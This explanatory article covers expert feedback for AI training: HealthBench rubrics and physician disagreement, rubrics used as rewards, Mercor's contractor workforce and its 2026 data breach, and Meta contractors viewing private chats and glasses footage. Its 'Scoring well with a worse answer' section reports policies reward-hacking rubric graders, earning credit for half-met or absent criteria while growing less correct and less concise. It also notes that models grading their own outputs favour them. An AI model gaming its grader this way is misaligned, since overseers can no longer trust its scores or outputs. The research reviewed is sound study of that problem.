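Their method also penalises only the mistakes that the simulation reveals. In most of the experiments, customers learned about the product they had bought but not about the ones they had passed over. In one case, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the chatbot trained with hindsight recommended one at $950 as the only suitable choice without mentioning another at $770. The customer got what they had asked for and had no reason to complain. Showing customers the details of all three products would expose the omission, and Liang and colleagues found that doing so brought ratings and real value closer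 together.

Shopping is an easy case for the method because the simulator only has to look up whether a television has 8K resolution. To judge advice about chest pain the same way, it would have to predict what happens to a patient who follows the advice, and developers would still need physicians to assess the prediction.

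## HealthBench: physicians' judgement turned into scoring criteria

When a physician compares two answers about chest pain, the comparison shows which one they preferred but not why. In May 2025, OpenAI released HealthBench, a test of how well chatbots handle health questions. Instead of comparing answers, physicians wrote a rubric for each question, a list of what a response should and shouldn't contain, with points for each criterion. A language model checks responses against the rubric.

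OpenAI built HealthBench with 262 physicians from 60 countries, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). Its 5,000 conversations imitate real ones. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that some are synthetic and others come from people trying to make models fail, so the physicians probably didn't have to read real patients' messages. The test has 48,562 scoring criteria, about ten per conversation.

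As TechRound explains, each criterion is worth up to 10 points, or carries a penalty if it describes a mistake. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 acts as the grader and decides which criteria a response meets. The score is the total for those criteria, divided by the most points a response could earn. Here is an invented rubric for a question about chest pain:

| Criterion | Points | Does the response meet it? |
|---|---|---|
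| Tells the person to call an ambulance | +10 | Yes |
| Asks about other symptoms | +6 | No |
| Uses plain language | +4 | Yes |
| Recommends a drug without asking about allergies | −5 | Yes |

The last criterion describes a mistake, so meeting it deducts 5 points. The response therefore gets 10 + 4 − 5 = 9 points out of a possible 20, a score of 0.45.

### How often experts agree

Someone still has to decide whether a response meets each criterion, and physicians often disagree. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 yes-or-no judgements that OpenAI had collected from 186 physicians. Usually two physicians judged the same response against the same criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

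Physicians agreed in about 77% of cases, but much of that agreement would be expected by chance, because they also said "yes" 77% of the time. Two people who said "yes" at random that often would agree in 0.77² + 0.23², or about 65%, of cases. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect agreement, the physicians score only about 36.

OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's grades with the physicians' using macro F1, which gives "met" and "not met" equal weight, so a grader can't score well by always answering "met". GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, while physicians measured against one another scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the subject. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as much as they agreed with each other.

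Dropping unreliable raters, as Scale did for OpenAI in 2019, would hardly help here. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven physicians who were unusually strict or lenient, the disagreement rate changed by 0.06 percentage points. Missing information mattered more. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases where the conversation left out something that a follow-up question could have settled, compared with 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. More complete conversations should therefore reduce disagreement, but these categories explain only about 3% of the variation. No physician judged the same case twice, so some of the remaining variation may come from individual physicians judging inconsistently.

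Experts in other fields don't agree much more often. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tested models from OpenAI and other companies on work from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. Professionals compared the models' work with human experts' work without being told which was which. The project's experts had 14 years' experience on average. Two graders agreed 71% of the time, counting it as half an agreement when one called a tie and the other picked a winner. That is close to the 72.6% for InstructGPT's contractors, though GDPval's tasks were much harder.

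OpenAI's automated grader for the same work agreed with the experts 66% of the time. It did worse when grading OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to evidence that models favour their own responses, which is a reason for caution about HealthBench, where an OpenAI model grades other OpenAI models.

### When physicians could no longer improve the answers

OpenAI also asked physicians to write responses, and gave some of them a model's responses to edit. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that physicians could improve the responses of models from September 2024, while physicians who worked without a model's responses scored lowest. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 outscored the physicians, and editing no longer helped.

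This suggests that physicians' own answers are now a poor target for training a strong model. Physicians may still be able to judge the model's answers, since physicians wrote the criteria on which their own answers scored lower. Noticing that a response has left something out is often easier than remembering everything while writing one. HealthBench also gives points for coverage, and a physician answering a patient may sensibly be brief.

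OpenAI's follow-up, HealthBench Professional, partly addresses this objection. It has 525 cases based on clinicians' questions, and *InclusionMed* (2026) notes that the benchmark adjusts scores for length because long responses can sway an automated grader. Physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7, compared with 59.0 for GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's product for clinicians and 48.1 for GPT-5.4 alone, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. OpenAI has since released newer models. Neither test measures what happens to patients who follow the advice.

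### From a test to a training reward

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* describes both tests as ways to measure progress. Other researchers have used the same kind of score as a reward. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a model with 7 billion parameters write 16 responses to each prompt, and a grader scored each one against the prompt's rubric. In the simplest version, the reward was

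r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … )

where w is the weight of a criterion and c is 1 if the response meets it and 0 otherwise. They phrased mistakes as things to avoid, so that avoiding one earned credit.

The training method was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each response's score with the average for its group, the responses to the same prompt, as Cursor does in simulation. It then divides the difference by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. If four responses score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, the average is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.14, so the best response gets about +1.4, the worst about −1.4 and the other two 0.

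Partial credit is useful here because GRPO gets no training signal when all the responses to a prompt get the same score. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hard prompt on which each response has a 10% chance of passing. With eight responses, all of them fail 43% of the time (0.9⁸). In the paper's experiment, only 6.5% of groups had differing scores under a pass-or-fail reward, compared with 44% with partial credit.

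Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics with a grader that gave each response a mark from 1 to 10. Rubrics improved the HealthBench score by up to 31% in relative terms, and accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, by up to 7%. They also ran a smaller comparison, training on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and testing on 1,000 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
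| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Marks from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Marks from 1 to 10, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Criteria written by a model without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Criteria written by people | 34.8% |
| Criteria written by a model with reference answers | 35.9% |

In the three rubric versions, the grader gave one overall mark based on the criteria instead of adding up points. This worked better than fixed weights in the main experiments. However, GPT-4o-mini was the grader in both training and the main tests, so some of the gain may come from learning what that grader scores highly. Later work by some of the same researchers shows that GPT-4o-mini is easy to exploit as a grader.

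### Who should write the criteria

Models wrote all the criteria in Gunjal and colleagues' two main training sets, using reference answers in place of expert advice. The table suggests that this can work as well as having people write the criteria. The score was 35.9% with criteria written by models and 34.8% with criteria written by people, a gap too small to show that models do it better. The reference answers were important, because the score fell to 32.0% without them.

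Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClinAlign*, divided the work between physicians and a model. They started with 7,034 medical questions from public collections, each with two responses. Three physicians each chose the better response. All three agreed on 55.2% of questions, so two physicians agreed about 70% of the time on average. Individual physicians matched the original users' choices only 60% to 64% of the time. GPT-5.1 then drafted criteria to reflect the physicians' majority choice. One physician suggested corrections, and another checked the result. If they disagreed, the draft was corrected and checked again, up to three times.

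The researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters on several versions of the criteria:

| Criteria used in training | Whole of HealthBench | Hardest questions |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 40.6% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.1's drafts | 46.9% | 21.2% |
| Drafts revised by physicians | 51.0% | 22.9% |
| General principles applied by GPT-5.1 | 51.1% | 24.4% |
| The same principles, with 16,872 more questions | 52.9% | 27.2% |

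The drafts alone produced 90% of the gain from physician-revised criteria on the hardest questions, but only about 60% on the whole test. The drafts also relied on the physicians' choices, so these figures understate what the physicians contributed. The principles were 119 general rules that the researchers and physicians derived from the revised criteria. One was to state the limits of advice given without an examination. GPT-5.1 could then use the relevant principles to write criteria for new questions, so no physician had to.

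The physicians worked 632.2 hours at $24 an hour, which cost $15,172.80, or about $2.16 per question. The cost is low partly because of the hourly rate and partly because the physicians worked quickly, spending a combined 5.4 minutes on each question. If that time covers the three initial choices as well as the reviews, each physician spent only about a minute at a time. This may be enough to spot an obvious error in a draft, but hardly enough to check a complicated treatment plan.

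A small amount of expert time may be more useful when one rubric fits every prompt. Bansal and colleagues, at the investment company Vanguard, trained a model to rewrite search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades, and the team condensed the explanations into four criteria. Training with these criteria and an automatic score for finding the answer improved search results by up to 6.7% over pass-or-fail rewards. But the training and test questions came from a general collection rather than finance, and the automatic score used known answers, so it is unclear how much the experts contributed.

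### Rubrics compared with direct comparisons

GDPval shows that direct comparisons are expensive when the work is difficult. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and an expert's first review of a task took 109 minutes, worth about $86 at typical wages. Asghari and colleagues' efficient method needed nearly 20,000 choices, which at an hour each would take one person about ten years of full-time work.

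| | Direct comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Expert hours | Experts read every pair of responses they judge | Experts write or revise the criteria once for each prompt |
| After the policy changes | Old choices describe old responses | The criteria still apply, but may miss new mistakes |
| Delay | Each new batch has to wait for experts | Experts delay the start, then a model grades responses as they arrive |

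Gunjal and colleagues' medical training set had about 20,000 prompts, so a single pass with 16 responses per prompt meant scoring about 320,000 responses. No expert could read that many, but a model can check them all against the same criteria. This saves the most expert time if the experts don't have to revise the criteria later. When the policy learns to satisfy a vague criterion without doing what its author intended, someone has to notice and rewrite the criterion.

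*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) automates much of this revision. After each stage of training, it gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the policy often fails and proposes clearer wording for ambiguous criteria. It keeps a new wording only if the grader then agrees more closely with a separate set of reference judgements and the original requirement stays the same. The whole method, which also includes stricter grading, improved scores on HealthBench's hardest questions by 2.46 to 3.19 percentage points.

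Comparisons still have one advantage over rubrics, which is that a physician can prefer a response for a reason the rubric's writers did not anticipate and so left out of the criteria.

### Scoring well with a worse answer

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a rubric score can rise without the response improving: the grader can misapply a criterion, or the rubric can omit something important.

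To measure grading errors, they trained medical policies with either GPT-4o-mini or a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, as the grader. They then had three leading models check the criteria that the grader newly credited a policy with satisfying. With GPT-4o-mini, the share of these credits that all three models rejected grew from 39% to 65% during training. The policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Gao and colleagues found the same rise and fall with reward models. With the stronger grader, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%, and the HealthBench score was still rising when training ended.

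GPT-4o-mini seemed an adequate grader before training because it agreed with the three models on 83% of medical criteria. But training steers a policy towards responses that benefit from the grader's mistakes in the other 17%. The grader often accepted a response that met only half of a two-part criterion, or gave credit for a claim that the response never made.

Fan and Yoon describe a patient who asked how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent, and whether this varied by region. The criterion required the model to ask where the patient lived, but the response only said that guidelines differed between regions. The grader still gave it full credit. In a broader test, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 responses and deleted everything that satisfied a particular criterion. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit 82.0% of the time, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so 69.8% of the time. Their stricter grading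 gives separate scores for whether the response contains the required content, whether it satisfies the criterion and whether the evidence supports it, then uses the lowest of the three.

Better grading can't fix a rubric with missing criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three leading models compare responses from the original model with those from the policy trained with the stronger grader. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of medical prompts when they had the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness had improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

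A likely reason is that 90.2% of the points in these rubrics were for including something, such as a fact or a warning, and only 8.6% were for being correct or leaving something out. It is much easier to list the facts a response needs than all the ways it could mislead. HealthBench's physician-written criteria are less lopsided, but 76.1% of their weight is still for including things.

This evidence is limited because no physician compared the responses, and the models may penalize length more than patients would. Rubrics also don't always produce longer responses. *Autorubric* (2026) describes training on about 320 prompts with expert-curated criteria, in which the average response length fell by a third while the rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795. However, it used the same test prompts to choose the best version of the model and to measure the improvement, so the gain may be slightly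 overstated.

Researchers have proposed several other defences. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out randomly chosen criteria at each step, which makes it harder for the policy to learn to exploit any one of them. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for faults in the rubric and repairs them before training starts.

### Whose values set the points

Adding up points also means deciding how far good elements of a response can make up for a mistake. In the chest pain example, a response that meets all four criteria but recommends a drug without asking about allergies gets 15/20, or 0.75. A response that avoids this mistake but doesn't ask about other symptoms gets 14/20, or 0.70. Training would therefore favour the riskier response. If the penalty were 8 points instead of 5, the riskier response would score 0.60 and training would favour the other one.

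Physicians could reasonably disagree about that penalty. OpenAI lists differences in risk tolerance and communication style among the reasons its physicians disagreed. Borgohain and Mariathas used three language models to classify the criteria. The models labelled about 70% of them as value judgements, though their labels often differed on which ones. For the agreement figures, physicians judged only whether a response met a criterion, not whether the criterion belonged in the rubric or how many points it should carry. They did this for only 34 of the more than 48,000 criteria, all of which OpenAI used across many conversations.

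*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical test, uses 30 criteria for each case and gives no credit to a response that meets too few of them. Physicians helped set this threshold. It prevents an inadequate response from earning credit for meeting a few easy criteria, but choosing it still requires judgement.

Direct comparisons involve the same trade-offs. If most raters prefer a thorough response with a risky recommendation, a reward model will learn to prefer it too, and nobody will have written down how much risk is acceptable. With a rubric, another physician can at least see the 5-point penalty and argue that it should be 8.

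## Mercor: hiring experts, and what a data breach interrupted

AI developers need experts to write rubrics and judge difficult answers, and often hire them through suppliers. One of the largest is Mercor, a San Francisco company that pays professionals by the hour to produce training data. Its clients have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

Three 19-year-olds founded Mercor in 2023 to match overseas engineers with technology companies. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature about people who train AI, reports that Mercor changed its business because so many AI developers asked it for professionals. No program can check whether a financial analysis or an advertisement is good, so developers began paying professionals to write down what good work looks like.

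In November 2026, Mercor's chief executive announced a new investment that valued the company at $20 billion, twice its value in October 2025. The announcement, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), describes a network of more than five million experts "getting paid to train frontier AI models". In August, The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reported that Mercor paid 30,000 contractors each day, less than 1% of that network.

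### Who applies, and how Mercor screens them

The contractors include lawyers, doctors, financial consultants, cooks and osteopaths, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes the wider workforce as a mix of professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, recent graduates with advanced degrees, and people with full-time jobs who do this work in the evenings. Experts are therefore probably easiest to hire in fields where other work is scarce.

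凤凰网 describes a writer, called Katya as a pseudonym, whose content marketing work had dried up because of AI. A LinkedIn advertisement offered copywriting work from $45 an hour and led to a Mercor page that asked for a video interview with an AI called Melvin. Katya thought it looked like a scam and closed the page, but went back a few weeks later, still unemployed. Melvin asked specific questions about Katya's CV. The job offer came some weeks later and required a background check and monitoring software on Katya's computer.

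An interview like this can show that someone knows their field, but it is less clear whether it can identify good raters. Wen and colleagues hired 20 programmers who knew Python and dropped half of them during training.

### What an hour costs

Pay varies widely between fields. The table combines rates from PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, and from the website AI Productivity. The last row is from Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a union survey of 160 US data workers, who mostly do more routine work than Mercor's specialists.

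| Work | Hourly pay | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil rights attorney | up to $400 | October 2026 | PYMNTS |
| Dermatologist | up to $250 | 2026 | AI Productivity |
| Condensed matter physicist | $170 | October 2026 | PYMNTS |
| Poet | $150 | 2026 | AI Productivity |
| Software engineer | up to $120 | October 2026 | PYMNTS |
| Social media marketer | $45 | 2026 | AI Productivity |
| Data labeller on a Meta project | $21, then $16 | late 2025 | AI Productivity |
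| US data worker (median) | $15 | 2025 | Communications Workers of America |

The top rates are advertised rates, and they are a poor guide to what a typical contractor earns. The Star reports that Mercor pays out more than $4 million a day, which is about $133 each when divided among 30,000 people. *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) describes platforms recruiting professionals at $100 an hour or more. At $100 an hour, a contractor would earn $133 in 80 minutes. Most contractors must either work short days or earn much less than $100 an hour, and probably many do both.

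Some published research has paid experts far less than these rates. The physicians who revised rubrics for Lyu and colleagues worked 632 hours at $24 an hour, for a total of about $15,000. At the dermatologist's rate, the same hours would have cost about $158,000.

### Ten thousand comparisons in a week

Suppose a developer wants 10,000 comparisons of answers about condensed matter physics within a week, before the policy changes much. The cost depends mainly on how long each comparison takes. Choosing between two short explanations might take five minutes. An hour is realistic for long pieces of work, since the comparisons in GDPval took over an hour on average.

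| | 5 minutes each | 60 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 833 hours | 10,000 hours |
| Cost at $170 an hour | $142,000 | $1.7 million |
| Experts needed, working 40 hours that week | 21 | 250 |
| Experts needed, working 10 hours that week | 84 | 1,000 |

The costs include only the experts' pay. Mercor's fee, training and quality checks would add to them. If half the recruits failed the training, as half of Wen and colleagues' programmers did, the developer would have to recruit twice as many experts as it needed.

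A large AI company can afford $1.7 million, but it would find it much harder to hire 250 condensed matter physicists full-time for the same week, or 1,000 who also have other jobs. It could spread the work over ten weeks with only 25 full-time physicists, but by then the policy may have changed several times. So for difficult subjects, a shortage of experts delays labelling, and money only partly fixes this.

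Rubrics ease this problem, but they are also slow to write. On Katya's first project, several hundred people wrote prompts, ideal answers and detailed criteria for judging answers, and each task took several hours. Other workers then reviewed the results.

### Projects that stop without warning

Katya's project paused two days after Katya joined it, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was cancelled. Mercor soon offered another job, scoring real users' conversations with a chatbot. Having just lost one job so suddenly, Katya accepted. The introductory video call was at 6:30 on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after Katya signed the contract. Katya then worked until too tired to stay awake.

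The same thing happened on a much larger scale in late 2025 with Musen, a project for Meta. More than 5,000 people worked on it at its peak, according to Briefly's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*, which quotes Business Insider. Several contractors had recently heard that it would last until the end of the year, but they then learned by email that it was ending because of "project scope changes". Mercor offered them a similar project at lower pay. AI Productivity reports that the rate fell from $21 to $16 an hour, and that Mercor promised steadier work and a higher limit on hours in return. A Mercor spokesperson called Business Insider's information "inaccurate" but wouldn't say which details were wrong.

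A workforce that can start within the hour lets the buyer get human feedback on a new version of a model almost immediately, if the right people are free. But experts who learn a project's standards and then lose the work take that knowledge with them. The close supervision that Stiennon and colleagues gave their raters is hard to provide on a project that may last a week.

The union survey suggests that quality suffers when training is rushed. Of the 160 workers, 87% said they were regularly given tasks for which they weren't adequately trained. Among those given an estimated time for each task, more than half said it was often too short to do the task accurately. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for that time. Unhappy workers may have been more likely to answer a union's survey, and Mercor's specialists may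 be better off. Still, keeping raters available at short notice costs money, and the workers surveyed mostly bore that cost by waiting unpaid.

### Experts who ask a chatbot

A contractor working from home can paste the task into a chatbot and submit its answer, which is especially tempting for someone with a time limit and a second job. The developer would then believe it was paying $170 an hour for a physicist's judgement, when it was getting AI feedback that it could have produced itself for a few cents.

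Agreement rates wouldn't reveal this, and could make it look like an improvement. Suppose raters are right 84% of the time and agree with each other 73% of the time. If half the labels instead came from one chatbot that is also right 84% of the time and always gives the same answer to the same question, a quarter of all pairs of labels would be two copies of the chatbot's answer. Those pairs would always agree, so the overall agreement rate would rise from 73% to about 80%, with no gain in accuracy.

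Rubrics are vulnerable too. A chatbot can write a plausible list of criteria for almost any task, but it will tend to leave out the criteria it doesn't know, which are the ones a developer most needs an expert to supply.

Monitoring software is one defence, since it could show that a contractor had a chatbot open. But honest experts have good reasons to look things up, and many professionals now use AI in their ordinary work. The buyer has to decide whether it wants a physicist's unaided opinion or one formed after consulting a model. Monitoring also creates another store of sensitive data, this time about the experts.

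### The breach

Mercor suffered a data breach in March 2026. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) traces the attack to a hacking group called TeamPCP. The group first compromised Trivy, a security scanner, and used it to get the login details of someone who maintained LiteLLM, a free software library that connects programs to AI services. It then published two altered versions of LiteLLM, which collected passwords and access keys from the computers that ran them.

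The altered versions were online for about 40 minutes. LiteLLM has 97 million downloads a month, so an average 40 minutes would bring about 90,000, though not all of them would be of the newest version. Mercor was one of the victims. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), which it sent to affected experts, states that the intruder had access to some of its systems from 24 to 30 March and downloaded data. (The Next Web dates the altered versions to 27 March, which is too late if Mercor's dates are right.)

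A second group, Lapsus$, then claimed to have Mercor's data, and it published samples. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that the samples appeared to include Slack messages, support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The group claimed to have up to four terabytes. According to The Next Web, which drew on the hackers' claims and court filings, about three-quarters of this was recorded interviews and identity documents, and most of the rest was source code. The data may have included the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people.

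Mercor has confirmed much less than that. In its update of 25 June, after outside investigators had finished their work, Mercor (2026) said that "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts had sensitive information affected, but it didn't give a number. It also said it had no evidence of fraud. The two accounts could both be true, because 40,000 people would be only 0.8% of five million, although that is more people than work for Mercor on a typical day.

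Nolan describes reports that the thieves got AI companies' training secrets as unconfirmed. Mercor says the impact on customer information was "very limited", because many customers have the experts work on the customer's own platform. This is a reasonable explanation for stored rubrics and labels, but less reassuring for instructions, since supervisors may also explain a project in a chat channel. Katya's first project used Slack, and the hackers' samples appeared to include Slack data.

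### What stopped, and what carried on

By early April, Meta had paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI said it was investigating but kept its projects going, according to The Next Web, and Anthropic made no public comment. Mercor pays its contractors by the hour, so the pause presumably left those on Meta's projects without that income.

The damage a pause does to a developer depends on how long it lasts. Three months passed between the intrusion and the end of Mercor's investigation. Meta bought all 14 weekly batches of comparisons for Llama 2 over a similar length of time. A developer that stopped buying labels for three months could keep training, but with a reward model that grew steadily out of date. It could also go to another supplier, which would first have to recruit and train new people.

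The pause doesn't seem to have hurt Mercor for long. Mercor reported in June that every leading AI laboratory had recently given it more work, but it didn't name the labs, so Meta may not be one of them.

The experts began suing Mercor on 1 April. HR Dive found at least four proposed class actions in the federal court for Northern California that month, and Bindley (2026), in the Wall Street Journal, counted at least seven by 22 April. The plaintiffs in the cases HR Dive describes accuse Mercor of negligence, breach of privacy and breach of an implied contract, among other things. They may have trouble getting a trial, because Mercor's agreement with its workers sends disputes to private arbitration, according to ClaimsHero, a law firm seeking clients among the contractors. Mercor has offered the people affected two years of free credit monitoring.

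### Why a rubric is worth stealing

A developer's full set of rubrics shows which skills the developer is working on, what it counts as success and where its current model falls short, even if a single rubric, such as a list of criteria for a good tax memo, doesn't sound like a valuable secret. The instructions to raters show how the developer chooses its data and settles hard cases. The Next Web argues that competitors can copy a dataset more easily than a training method, and rubrics and instructions are a large part of the method.

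Rubrics are also more useful to a thief than comparisons are, because they aren't tied to one model's responses. A competitor could give a stolen rubric to a grader and start training the same day. If the developer was also using the rubric as a test, the leak spoils the test too, because a model trained on the criteria will score well without necessarily being better at the work.

Developers therefore tell the experts very little. Mercor's contractors sign strict non-disclosure agreements, and Katya's managers referred only to "the client" and never explained what the data was for. This secrecy lowers the quality of the experts' work. OpenAI's raters in 2019 rewarded copied sentences partly because the instructions didn't mention copying. Experts who don't know what a model is for have to guess how to fill gaps like that.

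### One supplier, several laboratories

Rival laboratories buy from the same few companies, so one breach can expose all of them. Suppose four laboratories share a supplier that has a 5% chance of a serious breach each year. Each laboratory's risk is 5%, the same as with a separate, equally secure supplier. But the chance that all four are hit in the same year is also 5%, compared with less than one in 100,000 if they used four independent suppliers. After a breach at the shared supplier, all four would be looking for replacement experts at once.

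Using several suppliers protects a laboratory against interruptions but makes leaks more likely. If it gives its instructions to three independent suppliers, each with a 5% risk of leaking them, the chance that at least one leaks is about 14%. Suppliers that build on the same software are not really independent, however. The compromise of LiteLLM, a free software library, affected thousands of companies, and a laboratory's backup supplier could easily have been another of them.

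A supplier's ownership can also raise worries about confidentiality. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that Meta agreed to pay nearly $15 billion for 49% of Scale AI, the company that had supplied OpenAI's raters in 2019. Any other laboratory still using Scale would be sending its instructions to a firm nearly half owned by a competitor. Mercor now also wants Chinese AI developers as clients, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. A non-disclosure agreement can stop an expert from passing one client's rubric to another, but the expert will still remember what they learned by writing it.

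### What experts owe their employers

Experts also know confidential information. Foody writes that professional work depends on knowing both how to do a task and how a particular company does it, with its own systems, policies and standards. An accountant is free to sell the first kind of knowledge, which is ordinary professional skill. The second kind often belongs to an employer or client, and the accountant may have signed an agreement not to share it.

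The line between general skill and a firm's property is hard to draw. A lawyer who writes criteria for a good merger agreement will think of the best ones they have seen. Listing what such an agreement should cover is probably general skill, but copying clauses from their firm's template may give away the firm's property. Neither Mercor nor its client could easily tell if the lawyer had done this.

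Some of the lawsuits allege that this has happened. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports claims that Mercor trained clients' models on material that other companies may own, and that it monitored contractors' computers and shared the data with clients. If the second claim is true, an expert who used the same laptop for Mercor and their day job could have exposed their employer's documents without uploading anything. Mercor told the Journal that it strongly disputes the "speculative claims" and complies with all relevant laws.

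Mercor's newer business avoids part of this problem by working directly with employers. At a company's request, it builds tests from the company's own workflows and helps train models for the company's use. The company can then decide which of its methods to reveal, but its files may also contain information about customers and patients, who haven't agreed to this use.

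## Meta's contractors: people reading private chats and footage

Experts can write rubrics about invented cases, but a developer needs someone to read real requests to learn how its product handles them. Meta has paid contractors to do this for its chatbot and for the AI assistant in its camera glasses. Contractors for both products told journalists what they had seen.

### Chats with names attached

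In August 2025, four contractors told Business Insider about their work on Meta's chatbot. Meta had hired them through Alignerr and Outlier, two platforms that recruit people to help train AI. They evaluated thousands of real conversations, some of them romantic and some like therapy sessions, according to The Hans India's *Meta Contractors Accessed Private AI Chats Containing Personal Data*. *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* (Smith, 2025) reports that users gave their real names, phone numbers and email addresses, and sent selfies and explicit photos.

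One contractor saw personal information in more than half of the thousands of chats they reviewed each week, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users’ Personal Data, Including Selfies*. The Hans India reports one worker's estimate of nearly 70%, possibly from the same person. These estimates are weak evidence about Meta's chats in general, since contractors saw only chats Meta had chosen for the project. But the contractors said that unredacted personal data was more common on Meta's projects than on similar work for other companies.

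Meta itself supplied some of the details, placing them next to the chat history. It told Fortune that it intentionally limits the personal information contractors see, but lets them see some on personalisation projects. That exception is hard to avoid, because nobody can judge whether an answer suits a particular user without knowing something about them.

It is unclear whether Meta used these ratings to train a reward model, but a rater comparing two responses would have had to read the same messages. Smith recalls earlier examples from 2019, when journalists found contractors listening to recordings from Apple's, Amazon's and Microsoft's voice products, and Facebook paused its own transcription of users' audio.

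### What the glasses recorded

Meta sold more than seven million pairs of its Ray-Ban camera glasses in 2025, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw*. Wearers can ask the assistant about what they see, and the glasses often send an image to Meta's servers to get the answer.

Naipanoi Lepapa, Ahmed Abdigadir and Julia Lindblom, reporting for the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten, investigated what happened to those images. Their report came out on 27 February 2026. Workers at Sama, an outsourcing company in Nairobi, told them about footage of people undressing, having sex and using the toilet. "I don't think they know, because if they knew they wouldn't be recording," said one worker, quoted in Daring Fireball's *Low-Wage Contractors in Kenya See What Users See* (2026). TechCabal's *Kenyan workers training Meta’s AI glasses*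 describes a clip in which the wearer put the glasses on a bedside table and his wife then came in and undressed.

Some of these recordings were probably accidental. UploadVR explains that after an update, an ordinary question such as "What kind of plant is this?" could make the assistant take a photo. If the glasses falsely detected "Hey Meta", they could therefore take a photo that nobody had asked for.

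Most of the Sama work was labelling, which needs no preference comparisons or reward model. Workers marked and described the objects in images so that Meta's AI could learn to recognise them. This work has the same confidentiality constraint as RLHF because a person has to see a picture to label it. According to a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline, the workers also read transcripts of conversations with the assistant and checked whether it had answered adequately, a task closer to RLHF.

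Meta says it filters the data first to protect people's privacy. The Decoder's *Meta sends private AI glasses footage to Kenya with few safeguards* reports that software automatically blurs faces, but workers said it sometimes failed. A former Meta employee agreed that it could miss faces and bodies in difficult light. The Next Web says nobody anonymised the footage. The Decoder's account is more likely to be right, since it draws on people from both Meta and its contractor.

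Sama required workers to sign non-disclosure agreements, banned personal phones and had cameras throughout its offices. These measures made it harder to copy a stranger's video, but workers still had to watch it. They also had no way to flag footage they thought someone had recorded without consent, according to The Next Web, although they were better placed than anyone at Meta to notice it.

### The contract, the inquiries and the lawsuits

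Meta paused its work with Sama while it looked into the claims, and ended the contract less than two months after the report. On 16 April, Sama told 1,108 employees that they would lose their jobs, with six days' notice. Meta said Sama didn't meet its standards, while Sama said Meta had never told it of any failure. Naftali Wambalo of the Africa Tech Workers Movement told the BBC that these were really "standards of secrecy" and that Meta didn't want workers speaking out. Meta hasn't responded to that allegation. The timing is consistent with it, but Meta could also have dropped Sama because the supplier had become an embarrassment.

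The UK's data protection regulator called the report "concerning" and asked Meta how it was meeting its legal obligations. The law firm Stephenson Harwood notes that Italy's regulator had already sent Meta questions about the glasses. On 31 March, Kenya's regulator confirmed that it had opened an investigation on its own initiative, according to HapaKenya (2026).

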